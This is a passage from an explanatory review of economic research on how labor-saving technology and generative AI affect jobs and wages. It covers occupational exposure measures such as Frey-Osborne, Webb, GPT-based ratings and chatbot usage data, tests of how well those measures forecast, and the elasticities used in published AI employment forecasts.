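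These losses were very uneven. Exposure to labor-saving technology raised the chance of losing one's job, with a sharp fall in earnings, by 1.1 percentage points from a base of about 17%. This small increase accounts for roughly half of the average loss. Average pay in an occupation understates most of the loss. It fell by only about 0.4% over five years, while pay fell by more than 2% for the people who were in the occupation at the start. When the lowest-paid clerks lose their jobs, the average pay of clerks rises even though no one has had a raise. Forecasts of how generative AI will affect people's earnings, and tests of those forecasts, therefore need data that follow individuals.

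Other workers in the same industry gained. Apart from the direct effects on exposed workers, a one-standard-deviation rise in an industry's overall exposure raised earnings there by about 2.5% over five years. This estimate captures part of what the direct comparison misses, but only within industries, so it still omits effects that reach the whole economy.

Kogan and colleagues also give parameters that a modeler could reuse. Their model matches the results when the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 1.7 in routine tasks and 0.9 in nonroutine ones, and the elasticity of demand for each task is 1.2. Cheaper technology reduces the demand for labor in a task if the elasticity of substitution is larger than the elasticity of demand, because firms then replace workers faster than the task's output grows. With these values, it reduces the demand for labor in routine tasks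 and increases it in nonroutine ones.

To use these numbers for generative AI, however, a forecaster has to decide which pair applies. Drafting a contract is nonroutine work, so the method of Kogan and colleagues would class a contract-drafting model as labor-augmenting and predict more jobs for lawyers. The method assumes that technology can't do nonroutine tasks without a worker. Their employment results support that assumption for the period up to 2016, but language models have since undermined it. The elasticity of 0.9 may therefore be far too low for tasks that generative AI can do on its own.

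Their findings on entrants cover only people who moved in from another industry, not graduates looking for a first job. Studies of robots also disagree about which group fares worse. Kogan and colleagues point out that Dauth et al. found that incumbents in Germany gained and entrants lost, and suggest that differences between American and European labor markets may explain such contrasts.

### The cost of being in a shrinking occupation

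A forecaster who expects an occupation to shrink also needs to estimate how much its workers will lose. In *Individual consequences of occupational decline*, Edin, Evans and colleagues (2023) estimated these losses for Swedes who were 25 to 36 years old in 1985, following them until 2013. They counted an occupation as declining if the matching American occupation lost more than a quarter of its jobs between the mid-1980s and 2016. These occupations included typists, office telephone operators and machine fitters.

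Workers in declining occupations earned about 5% less over those 28 years than people of the same age, sex, education, location and initial income in other occupations. The gap was about 2% when the comparison included only people in similar occupations and industries. Workers who had started in the lowest-paid third of their occupation lost more, between 8% and 11%.

Edin and colleagues regard these as upper limits on the average loss, because part of the gap probably comes from workers in the comparison group gaining from new technology.

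The study also reports its results as elasticities, which are easy to reuse. The elasticity of career earnings with respect to employment growth in the occupation was 0.08 to 0.13. If an occupation ends up about 30% smaller than it would have been, its existing workers can expect to lose roughly 2.4% to 3.9% of their earnings over the following decades. The losses are so small because most of the decline in an occupation shows up as people working elsewhere. The elasticity for still working in the same occupation in 2013 was 0.71 to 0.95.

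These numbers are optimistic for generative AI for two reasons. Sweden had strong unions and spent heavily on retraining, although the team's less precise American estimates were similarly modest. More importantly, the occupations declined over decades, so employers could shrink them by letting workers retire and hiring fewer people. Edin and colleagues note that workers in mass layoffs generally lose more. If companies adopt generative AI quickly and cut staff at once, estimates from layoffs would be the better choice.

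Like the Dutch robot study, this one leaves out would-be entrants, because it covers only people who had a job in 1985. Low losses among incumbents therefore don't show that entrants will do well.

The Swedish and American results conflict on who loses most. In Sweden, the lowest-paid workers in each occupation lost most, and Edin and colleagues think these workers found it hardest to switch. In the American patent data, losses from labor-saving technology hardly varied with pay, and losses from labor-augmenting technology fell on the best paid. Both results could be right, since the Swedish measure covers declines of every kind and the American one covers particular technologies. But a forecaster has no firm basis for predicting which workers within an occupation generative AI will hurt most.

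### Expert and inexpert tasks

Wages in an occupation can rise while employment falls. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Expertise*, explain this by the skill level of the tasks that automation removes. If it removes the tasks that need the least skill, the remaining work is harder, so fewer people are qualified to do it and they can command higher pay. If it removes those that need the most skill, more people can enter the occupation, which holds wages down.

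Taxi driving is an example of the second case. Drivers no longer need detailed knowledge of local streets because they have satellite navigation. As a result, Thompson told MIT Sloan, wages fell but many more people became drivers.

Lecture slides from MIT (2026) apply the idea to an occupation that loses a quarter of its tasks:

| Tasks that machines take over | Skill needed for the rest | Employment | Wages |
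|---|---|---|---|
| Inexpert tasks | rises | flat or lower | higher |
| Expert tasks | falls | higher | flat or lower |

Exposure is 25% in both rows, so a measure of exposure alone cannot predict whether employment or wages will rise or fall. Autor and Thompson tested the model on more than 300 American occupations from 1980 to 2018, and the changes in wages and employment fitted its predictions.

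This pattern may transfer best of those in the older evidence, because it depends on which tasks are left for people and not on how the machine does the rest. Autor and Thompson (2026) apply it to AI in *Beyond Job Displacement*. But someone still has to judge which tasks require expertise in each occupation, and the same task can differ between occupations. Checking documents may be the easiest part of a senior lawyer's job and the hardest part of an assistant's. If a language model takes it over, the pattern predicts fewer but better-paid senior lawyers, and more but worse-paid assistants.

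The employment prediction also assumes that newly qualified people can enter the occupation. Where a license is required, as in medicine, AI could remove much of the expert work without letting anyone new into the profession. The higher wages in the first row go to those who remain. If beginners learned the job by doing the easy tasks, the next generation will have trouble acquiring the expertise that has become more valuable.

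### Bank tellers and customer demand

Bessen's work on demand, and the bank teller example often cited with it, address how much more of a service customers will buy when it gets cheaper, which the evidence above doesn't settle. The number of tellers equals the number of branches times the tellers per branch, so if cash machines cut the tellers each branch needs by a third, banks need 50% more branches to keep teller employment steady. Until banking moved online, American banks opened more than enough new branches to do so.

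A forecaster can use this arithmetic but can't assume the same favorable result. Cheaper branches led to more branches because banks were competing for customers who wanted one nearby. Online banking removed the need to visit a branch. A forecaster studying customer-service agents has to ask whether companies will offer more help if each inquiry costs less to answer, or whether customers will need less help with their products.

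In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (2016), Bessen found that American occupations that used computers grew faster than others, but partly by taking work from other occupations. A graphic designer with desktop-publishing software, for example, can do what a typesetter used to do. Edin and colleagues cite his conclusion that technology had not, so far, been a net destroyer of jobs. Bessen's result means that early growth among heavy users of generative AI is weak evidence that everyone else is safe, because the people who lose work may be those who never use the tools.

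### Machine learning before language models

Machine learning in the 2010s is the technology most similar to generative AI, because both learn from examples. Two studies of it reach different conclusions about jobs.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole and colleagues (2025) studied American firms that used machine learning. They measured how much each firm's uses of AI overlapped with the tasks of each occupation. Demand for an occupation fell as the average exposure of its tasks rose. But at the same average exposure, demand held up better when the exposure was concentrated in a few tasks.

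For example, two jobs with ten equal tasks might each have an average exposure of 30%. In the first, AI does three tasks completely, and the worker can spend the freed time on the other seven. In the second, AI does 30% of every task, so the worker has no untouched task to move into. Employment should fall less in the first job. Hampole and colleagues also found that firms using AI became more productive and hired more across all occupations, which offset most of the losses in exposed occupations. The overall effect on employment was small.

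A forecaster can measure how concentrated exposure is for generative AI too, but the reassuring overall result may not carry over. Older machine-learning systems each did one narrow job, which makes concentrated exposure likely, whereas a language model can help a little with almost everything an office worker does. Firms that adopt AI may also grow by taking business from competitors, as firms that adopted robots did.

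Bonfiglioli et al., by contrast, found employment losses across commuting zones. They classed 19 computing and statistical occupations as AI-related, including software developers, database administrators and data scientists, and compared the growth of these occupations between 2000 and 2020 with changes in the share of people with a job. For each additional AI-related job per hundred workers, the employment rate fell by about 1.6 percentage points relative to other zones. This comes to about 0.6 points per decade in the average zone, although they warn against treating this figure as an estimate of what would have happened without AI.

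The size of the effect depends heavily on method. A simple regression gives a fall of 0.24 points, while a shift-share instrument based on each zone's mix of industries in 1980 gives a fall of 1.6. Bonfiglioli et al. argue that the simple estimate is too low because booming places both hire more people and adopt more AI. That is plausible, and the instrument passes a useful check, since later AI growth does not predict employment changes in the 1980s and 1990s. But they also report that earlier studies found no negative link between AI exposure and employment across occupations or industries. There is therefore still some doubt about the direction of the effect, and much more about its size.

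Their comparison with other technologies is more informative. The estimate for AI hardly changed when they controlled for robots, and separately for software, computers and communication equipment. Computers and software had small effects, while those of communication equipment were, if anything, positive. Services accounted for about 60% of the job losses from AI. Robots hurt production workers at most levels of education, whereas nearly all the losses from AI fell on people without a bachelor's degree, including those outside production jobs.

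The coefficient itself can't be used for generative AI, because a company can subscribe to a language model without employing programmers. Language models may also reduce the number of programmers, in which case the measure would fall as AI adoption rose.

The pattern across age groups is also hard to apply to generative AI. People aged 25 to 44 accounted for about 88% of the fall in employment, and those aged 16 to 24 for much less. Bonfiglioli et al. suggest that younger workers could update their skills more quickly. If that was the reason, it should also protect young workers from generative AI, but employment has fallen since 2022 among young people in the most exposed occupations.

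Early AI also differed from computers in how its effects on employment varied with pay. Computers polarized employment, whereas early AI reduced it most in the two lowest-paid fifths of occupations, reduced it slightly in the next two, and increased it in the best-paid fifth. A forecast that extended this pattern would predict that generative AI will increase employment among well-paid professionals, even though their tasks are among those it can do best.

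## Measuring which jobs generative AI reaches

Estimates from robots and software describe what happened in occupations whose tasks those technologies could do. To apply these estimates to generative AI, a forecaster first needs an exposure measure, which shows which occupations generative AI can affect and how strongly. Most exposure measures start from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes about 1,000 occupations and 19,000 tasks. They use different methods to determine whether a technology can do a task, and they often identify different workers as exposed.

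### Expert opinion and a classifier

In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2017) asked machine-learning experts to label a sample of occupations as automatable or not, given existing or foreseeable technology. They used these labels and O*NET's descriptions of the occupations to train a classifier, a program that learned from these examples which job characteristics went with the label "automatable". The classifier then gave each of 702 occupations a probability of automation, such as 99% for telemarketers and 0.4% for oral surgeons.

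Frey and Osborne estimated that about 47% of American jobs were in occupations with a probability of automation above 70%, which they called high risk. Low-paid jobs were generally at greater risk. Occupations were at lower risk if they involved handling objects in cluttered places, creative work, or social tasks such as negotiation.

The experts judged whole occupations, although most occupations mix tasks that machines can do with tasks they can't. Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025) note in *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* that this approach greatly overestimates the potential for automation. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues say it is also unclear how accurately the classifier sorted occupations, and they find some of its results surprising, such as the high probabilities for cooks and waiters.

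A more basic problem for generative AI is that the classifier extended the experts' opinions to hundreds of occupations, including their opinions about what machines could not do. Writers and authors got a 3.8% probability of automation, presumably because writing takes creativity. Language models now write well enough that creativity no longer protects these jobs.

### Patents and task descriptions

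Webb (2020) measured exposure from the text of patents instead of asking experts. Webb found AI patents by searching for terms such as "neural network", then extracted pairs of verbs and nouns from their titles, such as "diagnose" and "disease", and looked for the same pairs in O*NET's task descriptions. A task scored high if its pairs were common in the patents. Each occupation's score was the average of its tasks' scores, weighted by importance.

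Webb used this approach to score occupations for exposure to robots, software and AI, which makes the three technologies easier to compare. Exposure to robots and software is highest in low- and middle-wage jobs, while exposure to AI rises with wages and then falls slightly among the best-paid occupations.

Forecasters therefore can't use an old ranking of occupations in place of a new one. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues calculated how several measures correlate with wages, on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlation was −0.56 for Frey and Osborne's probabilities and +0.27 for Webb's AI scores. A forecaster would expect generative AI to affect mainly low-paid workers based on the first measure, but higher-paid workers based on the second.

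Webb's AI scores are also a flawed guide to generative AI because they predate ChatGPT and draw on patents, which mostly protect physical inventions. The five occupations with the highest scores include marine engineers, water treatment plant operators, and physicists.

### Ratings of time saved

Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock designed a measure specifically for language models in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023). Human raters and the model GPT-4 went through the tasks in O*NET. For each one, they judged whether a language model could cut the time it takes by at least half without lowering the quality. They chose among these answers:

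- **E0:** no.
- **E1:** yes, with a chatbot alone.
- **E2:** yes, but only with additional software, such as a program that lets the model search a company's files.

A further category, E3, covers tasks that need the model to work with images, and the summary score treats it like E2. The score that the team preferred, called beta, is

β = share of tasks rated E1 + 0.5 × share of tasks rated E2.

E2 tasks count for half because firms have to invest in additional software before they save any time. The team estimated that about 80% of American workers could see at least 10% of their tasks affected, and that 19% could see at least half of their tasks affected.

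The score does not distinguish between helping workers and replacing them. A task can get the same rating whether a model drafts replies for a clerk to check or answers customers with no clerk involved. The rubric also leaves out whether the saving is worth the cost.

Using a model to rate its own abilities gives fairly repeatable results, though the method may seem circular. Henseke and colleagues report that GPT-4's ratings matched those of human raters on 66% of tasks, but changed with the wording of the prompt. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) used three newer models to rate the tasks on different criteria, such as how much training data exists for them. The resulting occupation scores correlated at 0.72 with the beta scores.

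Repeatable ratings can still be wrong. The smallest of Schaal's three models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated almost any job with "technician" in its title, including library and forest technicians, as much more exposed than the other two did. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that a model's ratings may repeat common opinions from its training data rather than reflect how people work. If so, different models could give similar ratings because their training data contain the same opinions.

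The choice of threshold also affects the result. For their British index, Henseke and colleagues counted a task as exposed if a language model would cut the time it took with existing tools by at least 25%. They combined these ratings with a survey in which workers said how important each of 44 activities was in their own job, so two people with the same job title can have different scores. About 94% of British jobs had some exposure, but only 13% scored above 0.5, and none scored 1.

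This survey also avoids a problem with applying American task data abroad. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that a software developer in India may do quite different work from one in the United States. A forecast for another country can therefore start from the wrong tasks even if the ratings are correct.

### Records of actual use

AI companies can also track what people use their products for. Anthropic's Economic Index matches conversations with its chatbot, Claude, to tasks in O*NET. According to *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026), the index's January 2026 report published figures for the 17.2% of tasks that had enough conversations.

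In March 2026, Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic used these data to build a measure called observed exposure. It combines what language models could do in theory with what people use Claude for at work, and gives more weight to uses where Claude does a task than to uses where it assists. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) cites the measure's estimate that nearly 75% of computer programming tasks are automatable.

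Tomlinson and co-authors (2025) did something similar with 200,000 American conversations from 2024 with Microsoft's assistant Copilot. The resulting "AI applicability score", as Broady and colleagues describe it, combines how many of an occupation's activities people use Copilot for, how often Copilot succeeds, and how much of each activity it can cover. Interpreters and translators score 0.49, and roofers score 0.01.

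One drawback is that a conversation may resemble an occupation's work without replacing any of it. Passenger attendants score 0.47, well above editors at 0.37, probably because attendants spend much of their time answering questions and people often ask Copilot questions. A chatbot can explain a train timetable, but it cannot do the physical parts of the job, such as helping a passenger off the train.

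Usage data also reflect only one company's customers. They can miss tasks that AI does well but that few people have tried to give it, and tasks that firms have automated with another company's model. They are most useful for forecasting the next year or so, when adoption is likely to start from current uses. Over a longer period, AI use could extend beyond what people do with Claude or Copilot today.

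### One occupation scored twice

An invented example shows how much the method matters. Suppose a paralegal has five equally important tasks. The table shows their scores under the beta rubric and under a simple measure of use, which gives a task 1 point if paralegals regularly use a chatbot for it and 0 if they don't.

| Task | Rubric rating | Points toward beta | Points for use |
|---|---|---|---|
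| Summarize case documents | E1 | 1 | 1 |
| Draft letters to clients | E1 | 1 | 1 |
| Find earlier contracts in the firm's files | E2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Submit documents through the court's website | E2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Accompany witnesses to court | E0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | | **0.6** | **0.4** |

The two scores differ because the firm has not yet connected a language model to its files or to the court's website. Beta counts tasks that need those connections at half weight, and the measure of use counts them as zero. The first score also depends on the choice of 0.5 as the weight. It would be 0.8 if E2 tasks counted fully and 0.4 if they didn't count at all.

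The weights on the tasks also matter. Suppose that summarizing and drafting together take up 70% of the paralegal's week and the other three tasks take 10% each. Weighted by time, beta rises to 0.8 and the measure of use to 0.7. Most indices weight tasks by O*NET's importance ratings, but an important task may take little time.

No version of the score predicts whether the firm will employ fewer paralegals. The firm might use the time saved to take on more cases, or hire one paralegal instead of two.

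### Scores belong to the models of their date

*GPTs are GPTs* told raters to assume the GPT-3.5 models that ChatGPT used at the time, although GPT-4's abilities also influenced the rubric. Models have improved greatly since then, so raters today would put some tasks in a different category. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2026) updated the rubric for newer models, with categories that run from no automation to full automation, in which the system does the whole task without routine human checks. Wan and colleagues report that the new scores are strongly correlated with the original ones (R² = 0.76).

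Raters using a rubric like this one assume that models have certain general abilities, such as data analysis, and estimate how much time those abilities would save. Wan and colleagues tried a more detailed method. They had a language model play the part of a worker, break each task into steps, and estimate how long each step takes with and without a chatbot. They ran each simulation three times and used the median.

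One of the tasks was taking reservations at a restaurant. The estimated time saving was 80% to 100% under the updated rubric but no more than 25% in the simulation, partly because a chatbot with no connection to the restaurant's systems does little to help with the waiting list. A task counts as exposed if the time saving is 25% or more. Of 857 occupations, 68.7% had at least half of their tasks exposed under the rubric, compared with 46.6% in the simulation.

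The lower figure is probably closer to what a chatbot alone can do, because the simulation includes steps that the rubric leaves out. But a language model estimated how long each step takes, and no one timed real workers, so the estimates could be wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

Neither figure fully reflects the AI agents of 2026. An agent uses other software to carry out a series of steps, whereas the simulated worker had only a chatbot. According to the simulation, a system connected to the restaurant's waiting list would help a lot, and agents can have that connection. Wan and colleagues found that, apart from limits all chatbots share, such as being unable to do physical work, the main obstacles were privacy rules and companies' own closed software. Employers can remove some of these obstacles by giving an agent access to their software.

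In the paralegal example, an agent with access to the firm's files and the court's website would move two tasks from E2 to E1. Beta would rise from 0.6 to 0.8 even though the paralegal's work had not changed. Scores made for chatbots are therefore probably too low for office work done inside company software, and they probably need less correction for physical work.

If a study found that employment falls by a certain amount for each extra point of exposure, that coefficient applies to the scores the study used. Using it with the higher scores calculated for more capable models assumes that the newly exposed tasks will affect jobs in the same way as the earlier ones.

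### The record of forecasts based on exposure

In a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Broady and colleagues checked whether exposure scores corresponded to later changes in employment and wages. Tomlinson and co-authors had listed the 40 occupations with the highest Copilot scores and the 40 with the lowest. Broady and colleagues matched 70 of these 80 occupations to Frey and Osborne's probabilities and compared employment and wages in 2019 and 2024. The medians in the table below come from the changes they list for each occupation.

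| Risk according to Frey and Osborne | Occupations | Average change in employment | Median change in employment | Average change in wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (70% or more) | 36 | −3% | −3.5% | +26% |
| Moderate (30% to 69.9%) | 18 | −6% | −7.5% | +21% |
| Low (under 30%) | 16 | +8% | +0.5% | +22% |

On average, employment grew in the occupations Frey and Osborne rated low-risk and shrank in the others, which is broadly consistent with their ratings. But the averages count every occupation equally, whatever its size, so a few unusual ones have a large effect. Employment of fashion models, whom Frey and Osborne gave a 98% risk of automation, rose by 131%. Without them, the average for the high-risk group falls to about −6%, the same as for the moderate group.

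The low-risk average depends heavily on prosthodontists (specialist dentists, +55%) and supervisors of firefighters (+35%). Half of the low-risk occupations lost jobs, compared with 58% of the high-risk ones. This is a weak relationship for a measure that rates some occupations at under 1% and others at 99%.

Some of the successes were also easy to predict. Employment of switchboard operators fell by 47%, but mechanical switching had been replacing telephone operators long before 2017. A stricter test would compare the scores' predictions with those made by extending each occupation's earlier trend, but the study does not do this.

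Wages rose by similar amounts in all three groups. American consumer prices rose by more than 20% over these years, so purchasing power grew little. Broady and colleagues suggest that the slightly larger rise in the high-risk group may have occurred partly because less experienced workers left the group.

The results based on Copilot scores seem more hopeful. Employment grew by about 4% in the occupations with the highest scores and fell by about 1% in those with the lowest. Broady and colleagues take this as a sign that generative AI may have helped workers more than it replaced them in its early years.

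The yearly figures make that interpretation doubtful. Most of the growth in the high-scoring group came before 2023, when few people used generative AI at work. From 2022 to 2024, employment grew by only about 2% in the high-scoring group, against 5.7% in the low-scoring group, and the high-scoring group shrank slightly from 2023 to 2024. This does not show that AI eliminated jobs either, because the low-scoring occupations include a lot of manual work and recovered later from the pandemic, so they had more jobs to regain.

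Broady and colleagues say their results do not prove that automation or AI caused any of these changes. The study has no comparison that would separate the effects of AI from those of the pandemic, changes in demand or other influences. It also leaves out every occupation with a mid-range Copilot score. The Copilot scores come from conversations in 2024, at the end of the period, so comparing them with employment since 2019 does not test a forecast.

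Frey and Osborne's probabilities came first, but they concerned what machines could do over the next couple of decades. Employment in 2024 can show that they were a poor guide to the size of job losses over five years, but not whether they were right.

In *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?*, the economist Alan Blinder estimated in the late 2000s that employers could move between 22% and 29% of American jobs abroad. Massenkoff and McCrory note that, a decade later, most of the jobs identified as vulnerable had seen healthy employment growth. An employer who could move a job abroad might still keep it at home because of the cost of managing people at a distance, or because demand was growing. Exposure to AI is likewise a measure of what is possible, which can differ from what employers choose to do.

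### What a high score predicts

Exposure scores are best at predicting who uses AI. Henseke and colleagues found that, among British workers in 2023 and 2024, a score one standard deviation higher raised the predicted chance of using AI at work by 12 percentage points. Once they included their own index, older measures such as Webb's did not significantly improve the prediction. Schaal reports that Copilot use in the United States has a correlation of more than 0.7 with the scores from *GPTs are GPTs*.

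But in the simulations by Wan and colleagues, Claude had little or no recorded use on 79% of exposed tasks, those on which a chatbot could save at least a quarter of the time. People may use other products for some of these tasks, firms may need to change how they work before using AI for others, and some may never be worth automating. The score does not distinguish between these cases, so it cannot be used to predict when use will catch up with exposure.

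A high exposure score is a much weaker guide to employment. A South Korean study by Baek and Lee (2025), cited by Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, found higher employment in occupations with more AI exposure, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant after they controlled for other factors. In the payroll study of young Americans by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, exposure was associated with weaker employment, but the score alone was no basis for expecting losses among young workers in particular.

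Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues add that exposure measures take the existing way of working as given. Firms often change the whole process when they adopt an important technology. If courts began to take documents directly from law firms' software, the paralegal's task of submitting them would disappear, even if its exposure score was low. Exposure measures also leave out new tasks, which have no scores.

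An exposure score for one occupation also does not show which other jobs its workers could move to. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues mapped American occupations by the activities they share and found that the most exposed groups (management, office support, and business and finance) are near the center of the map. Workers in these groups have skills that many other jobs use, which should make it easier for them to move. But people from many other occupations might look for work in these groups, so if the groups shrink together, workers elsewhere could lose options too.

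## Turning older elasticities into a forecast

Exposure scores show which jobs generative AI could affect, but forecasters must still convert them into changes in employment, wages or output. Most of the numbers for this conversion come from older technologies. Two published forecasts show how economists do this. *Technology and Labor Markets* (Schmidt, Seegmiller and colleagues, 2025) uses patents and census records to predict which occupations AI will favor. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024) multiplies a few estimates together to predict how much AI will raise productivity, then forecasts its effect on inequality.

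### Matching patents to tasks since 1850

Schmidt and colleagues started from the model that Hampole and colleagues had used for machine learning, and applied it to all American patents since the mid-nineteenth century. To match inventions to the tasks they could do, they needed a list of each occupation's tasks. The earliest official descriptions date from 1939, so they had GPT-4o search the web and list the tasks of every census occupation in each decade from 1850 to 2010. It produced about 14 per occupation. For 1940, 1980 and 2010, the lists were much closer to the official descriptions of the same occupation than to those of other occupations.

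Another language model summarized each patent. The researchers then turned patents and tasks into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar when two texts have similar meanings. They counted a task as exposed to a patent if the match was among the closest 5%. A task's exposure in a given decade is the share of that decade's patents that match it.

Many of the matches make sense. Patents for automatic telephone exchanges match the work of telephone operators, and a refrigerator patent matches the work of ice dealers. But a patent for part of a cotton-picking machine matches the work of textile weavers, not that of the field workers the machine replaced. A match also doesn't mean that the invention replaced anyone. One patent for a calculating machine matches the accountant's task of preparing financial statements, which the machine probably made easier.

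The equation that links these measures to employment is, in simplified form,

employment growth = a × mean exposure + b × exposure concentration + c × industry spillover.

Mean exposure is the average exposure of an occupation's tasks. Exposure concentration is the variance, the average squared distance from that mean, and is zero when all tasks are equally exposed. The industry spillover is the growth in the number of patents relevant to the industry. It is a proxy for cheaper production and new products, which can raise demand for all of the industry's workers.

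In the model, a is negative if machines replace workers faster than cheaper output creates demand for the occupation, and b is positive because workers can move their time to tasks that machines don't do. The equation compares occupations in the same period, so it misses any effect common to all of them (the "missing intercept") and can't be used to predict total employment.

### Employment effects of past inventions

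The historical estimates have the expected signs. Employment growth over a decade was 11 to 13 percentage points lower in occupations with mean exposure one standard deviation higher. Among occupations with the same mean exposure, growth was 6 to 7 points higher where concentration was one standard deviation higher. In data from 1910 on, a similar increase in the industry's patent growth added 8 to 10 points.

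Inventors may target occupations where workers are already scarce, which would distort these estimates. Schmidt and colleagues therefore predicted patents in each field from earlier breakthroughs in other fields. For example, advances in information storage led to later advances in computing. The estimates for mean exposure and concentration hardly changed, but the method was too weak to check the ten-year spillover estimate.

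The estimated effects are large, but other factors explain far more of the variation in employment growth between occupations. The standard deviation of that growth is about 75% per decade, and the exposure measures and controls together account for less than 7% of the variation within a period. A forecast for any single occupation would therefore be very uncertain. Broad groups are easier to predict because many of the other influences average out. From 1910 to 2020, employment in the fifth of occupations with the most educated workers grew 3.1 percentage points a year faster than employment in the fifth with the least educated. In the model, technology accounts for 1.1 of those points. Technology also shifted employment toward better-paid occupations and those with more women.

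These long-run averages do not show that technology's effect on mental work changed over time. The table gives the coefficients for ten-year employment growth when Schmidt and colleagues split mean exposure by type of task.

| Type of task exposed | 1910–1970 | 1960–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | −1.8 | −2.6 |
| Cognitive | +5.3 | −1.3 |
| Interpersonal | no clear effect | no clear effect |

Before computers became widespread, employment grew faster in occupations whose cognitive tasks matched new inventions, presumably because the inventions helped people do those tasks. After the 1960s the coefficient on this exposure turned negative, which the researchers attribute to software that could do some of the tasks itself. An economist who used the earlier coefficient in 1970 to forecast the effects of office computers would have predicted more jobs in the exposed occupations, but exposure was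 associated with fewer. Combining the two periods doesn't help, because the coefficient for the whole century is close to zero and describes neither period. The later estimate is also less certain than the one for manual tasks, especially over twenty years.

The researchers also followed birth cohorts from one census to the next. The table below shows how much lower ten-year employment growth was when mean exposure was one standard deviation higher.

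| Group | Difference in employment growth |
|---|---|
| Aged 16–25 at the start | −2.4 points (not clearly different from zero) |
| Aged 26–45 at the start | −6.7 points |
| Aged 46–65 at the start | −11.4 points |
| Entrants (aged 16–25 at the end) | −9.1 points |

The oldest incumbents lost the most. Schmidt and colleagues think this is because new technology makes older skills less valuable, though some of these workers may simply have retired early. The age gap is also much smaller when the equation includes exposure concentration, which benefited the youngest incumbents most. Entrants lost more than young incumbents, so the results don't suggest that youth alone protects workers. The researchers still expect AI to hurt younger workers less than older ones, which payroll data since 2022 can test.

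### Old and new inputs in the employment forecast

To forecast the effects of AI, Schmidt and colleagues use an elasticity of substitution of 4.63 between AI capital and labor in their model. AI capital is the software and computing power that a firm uses to do a task. The elasticity means that when AI gets 1% cheaper relative to workers, firms use about 4.63% more AI per worker in that task.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from | Older evidence? |
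|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can take over | about one-third | Assumption about cognitive tasks | No |
| Substitution between AI capital and labor | 4.63 | Fitted to American employment since 1910 | Yes |
| Substitution between occupations | 1.34 | Study of equipment and occupations | Yes |
| Substitution between industries | 1.34 (1.72 in one variant) | Set equal to the line above; variant from Kogan and colleagues | Yes |
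| Substitution between tasks | 0.5 | Studies of earlier automation | Yes |
| Yearly fall in the price of AI | 14% | Computer hardware, 1984–2015 | Yes |
| Response of labor supply to pay | 0.42 | Study of the American labor market | Yes |
| Ease of moving time between tasks | 0.5 | Assumption | No |
| New products made possible by AI | varies by industry | AI patents, plus an estimate of products per patent | Partly |

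The model assumes that AI takes over all cognitive work that takes less than a year to learn, and half of the cognitive work that takes one to five years. This assumption largely determines which workers lose. Educated workers do more cognitive tasks, so the model predicts lower demand for them, the reverse of the historical pattern. The size of the predicted loss depends mostly on the older elasticities.

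The assumed price decline of 14% a year is steep and would make AI 78% cheaper after ten years. The figure for computers covers hardware, but an employer using a language model also pays people to check its output and connect it to other software. Those costs may fall more slowly, though the price of using the model itself could fall faster.

### A 6% decline or an 11% decline

In the baseline forecast, demand for labor in high-education occupations falls by 0.65% a year relative to low-education ones. Over ten years, this compounds to a relative fall of about 6% (1 − 0.9935¹⁰). Other forecasts use different assumptions.

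| Version of the forecast | Yearly change, high relative to low education | Change after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −0.65% | −6.3% |
| No new products from AI | −0.71% | −6.9% |
| Exposure scores from *GPTs are GPTs* | −1.21% | −11.5% |
| More substitution between industries (1.72) | −0.63% | −6.1% |

Changing the exposure measure nearly doubles the predicted decline, to about 11%. Changing the spillover parameter, the elasticity of substitution between industries, barely affects it, partly because the forecast compares occupations with each other. When an industry grows because its products get cheaper, it hires both accountants and cleaners, so much of the growth cancels out in the comparison. The parameter could still matter for total employment, which the model doesn't predict.

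Employment in high-education occupations could fall 6% relative to low-education ones and still grow in absolute terms. If low-education employment grew 10% over the decade, high-education employment would grow about 3%. If low-education employment didn't grow at all, high-education employment would shrink by 6%.

The model also implies a larger change in pay than in employment. With a labor supply elasticity of 0.42, employment in an occupation changes by only 0.42% when its relative pay changes by 1%. In the version without new products, relative employment falls by 0.71% a year, which requires relative pay to fall by about 1.7% a year, or roughly 16% over the decade. Employment figures alone therefore leave out most of the predicted harm to educated workers.

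Schmidt and colleagues expect demand to fall relative to middle-wage manual jobs by 0.85% a year for clerical and technical workers, 0.59% for managers, and 0.29% for sales workers and professionals. They also expect demand for occupations with many women to fall by 0.53% a year relative to those with few. In the discussion published with the paper, the economist Michèle Tertilt found this surprising, because teachers, nurses and childcare workers have jobs that seem hard to automate. She wondered whether the model exaggerates the effect by giving minor tasks as much weight as important ones. Papanikolaou, a co-author, replied that the prediction comes from the large number of women in clerical and administrative work.

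### How much depends on 4.63

None of the published variants changes the elasticity of 4.63, although it has a large effect on the forecast. For small changes, the model gives a simple formula for an occupation whose tasks are all equally exposed. When AI gets 1% cheaper, employment in the occupation changes, relative to others, by

−ζ × s × (ν − χ) ÷ (ζ + sν + (1 − s)χ) percent.

Here ν is the elasticity of substitution between AI capital and labor, χ is the elasticity between occupations (1.34), ζ is the labor supply elasticity (0.42), and s is capital's share of costs (0.4). With ν at 4.63, employment falls by 0.18% for each 1% fall in the price of AI, or by about 1.8% for a 10% fall.

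Three of the four authors also worked on the patent study by Kogan and colleagues, which found much lower elasticities. The next table shows the same formula with those values. The comparison is rough because the two models differ in some details.

| Elasticity between capital and labor | Source | Employment change when AI gets 10% cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Kogan and colleagues, nonroutine tasks | +0.5% |
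| 1.7 | Kogan and colleagues, routine tasks | −0.3% |
| 4.63 | Schmidt and colleagues | −1.8% |

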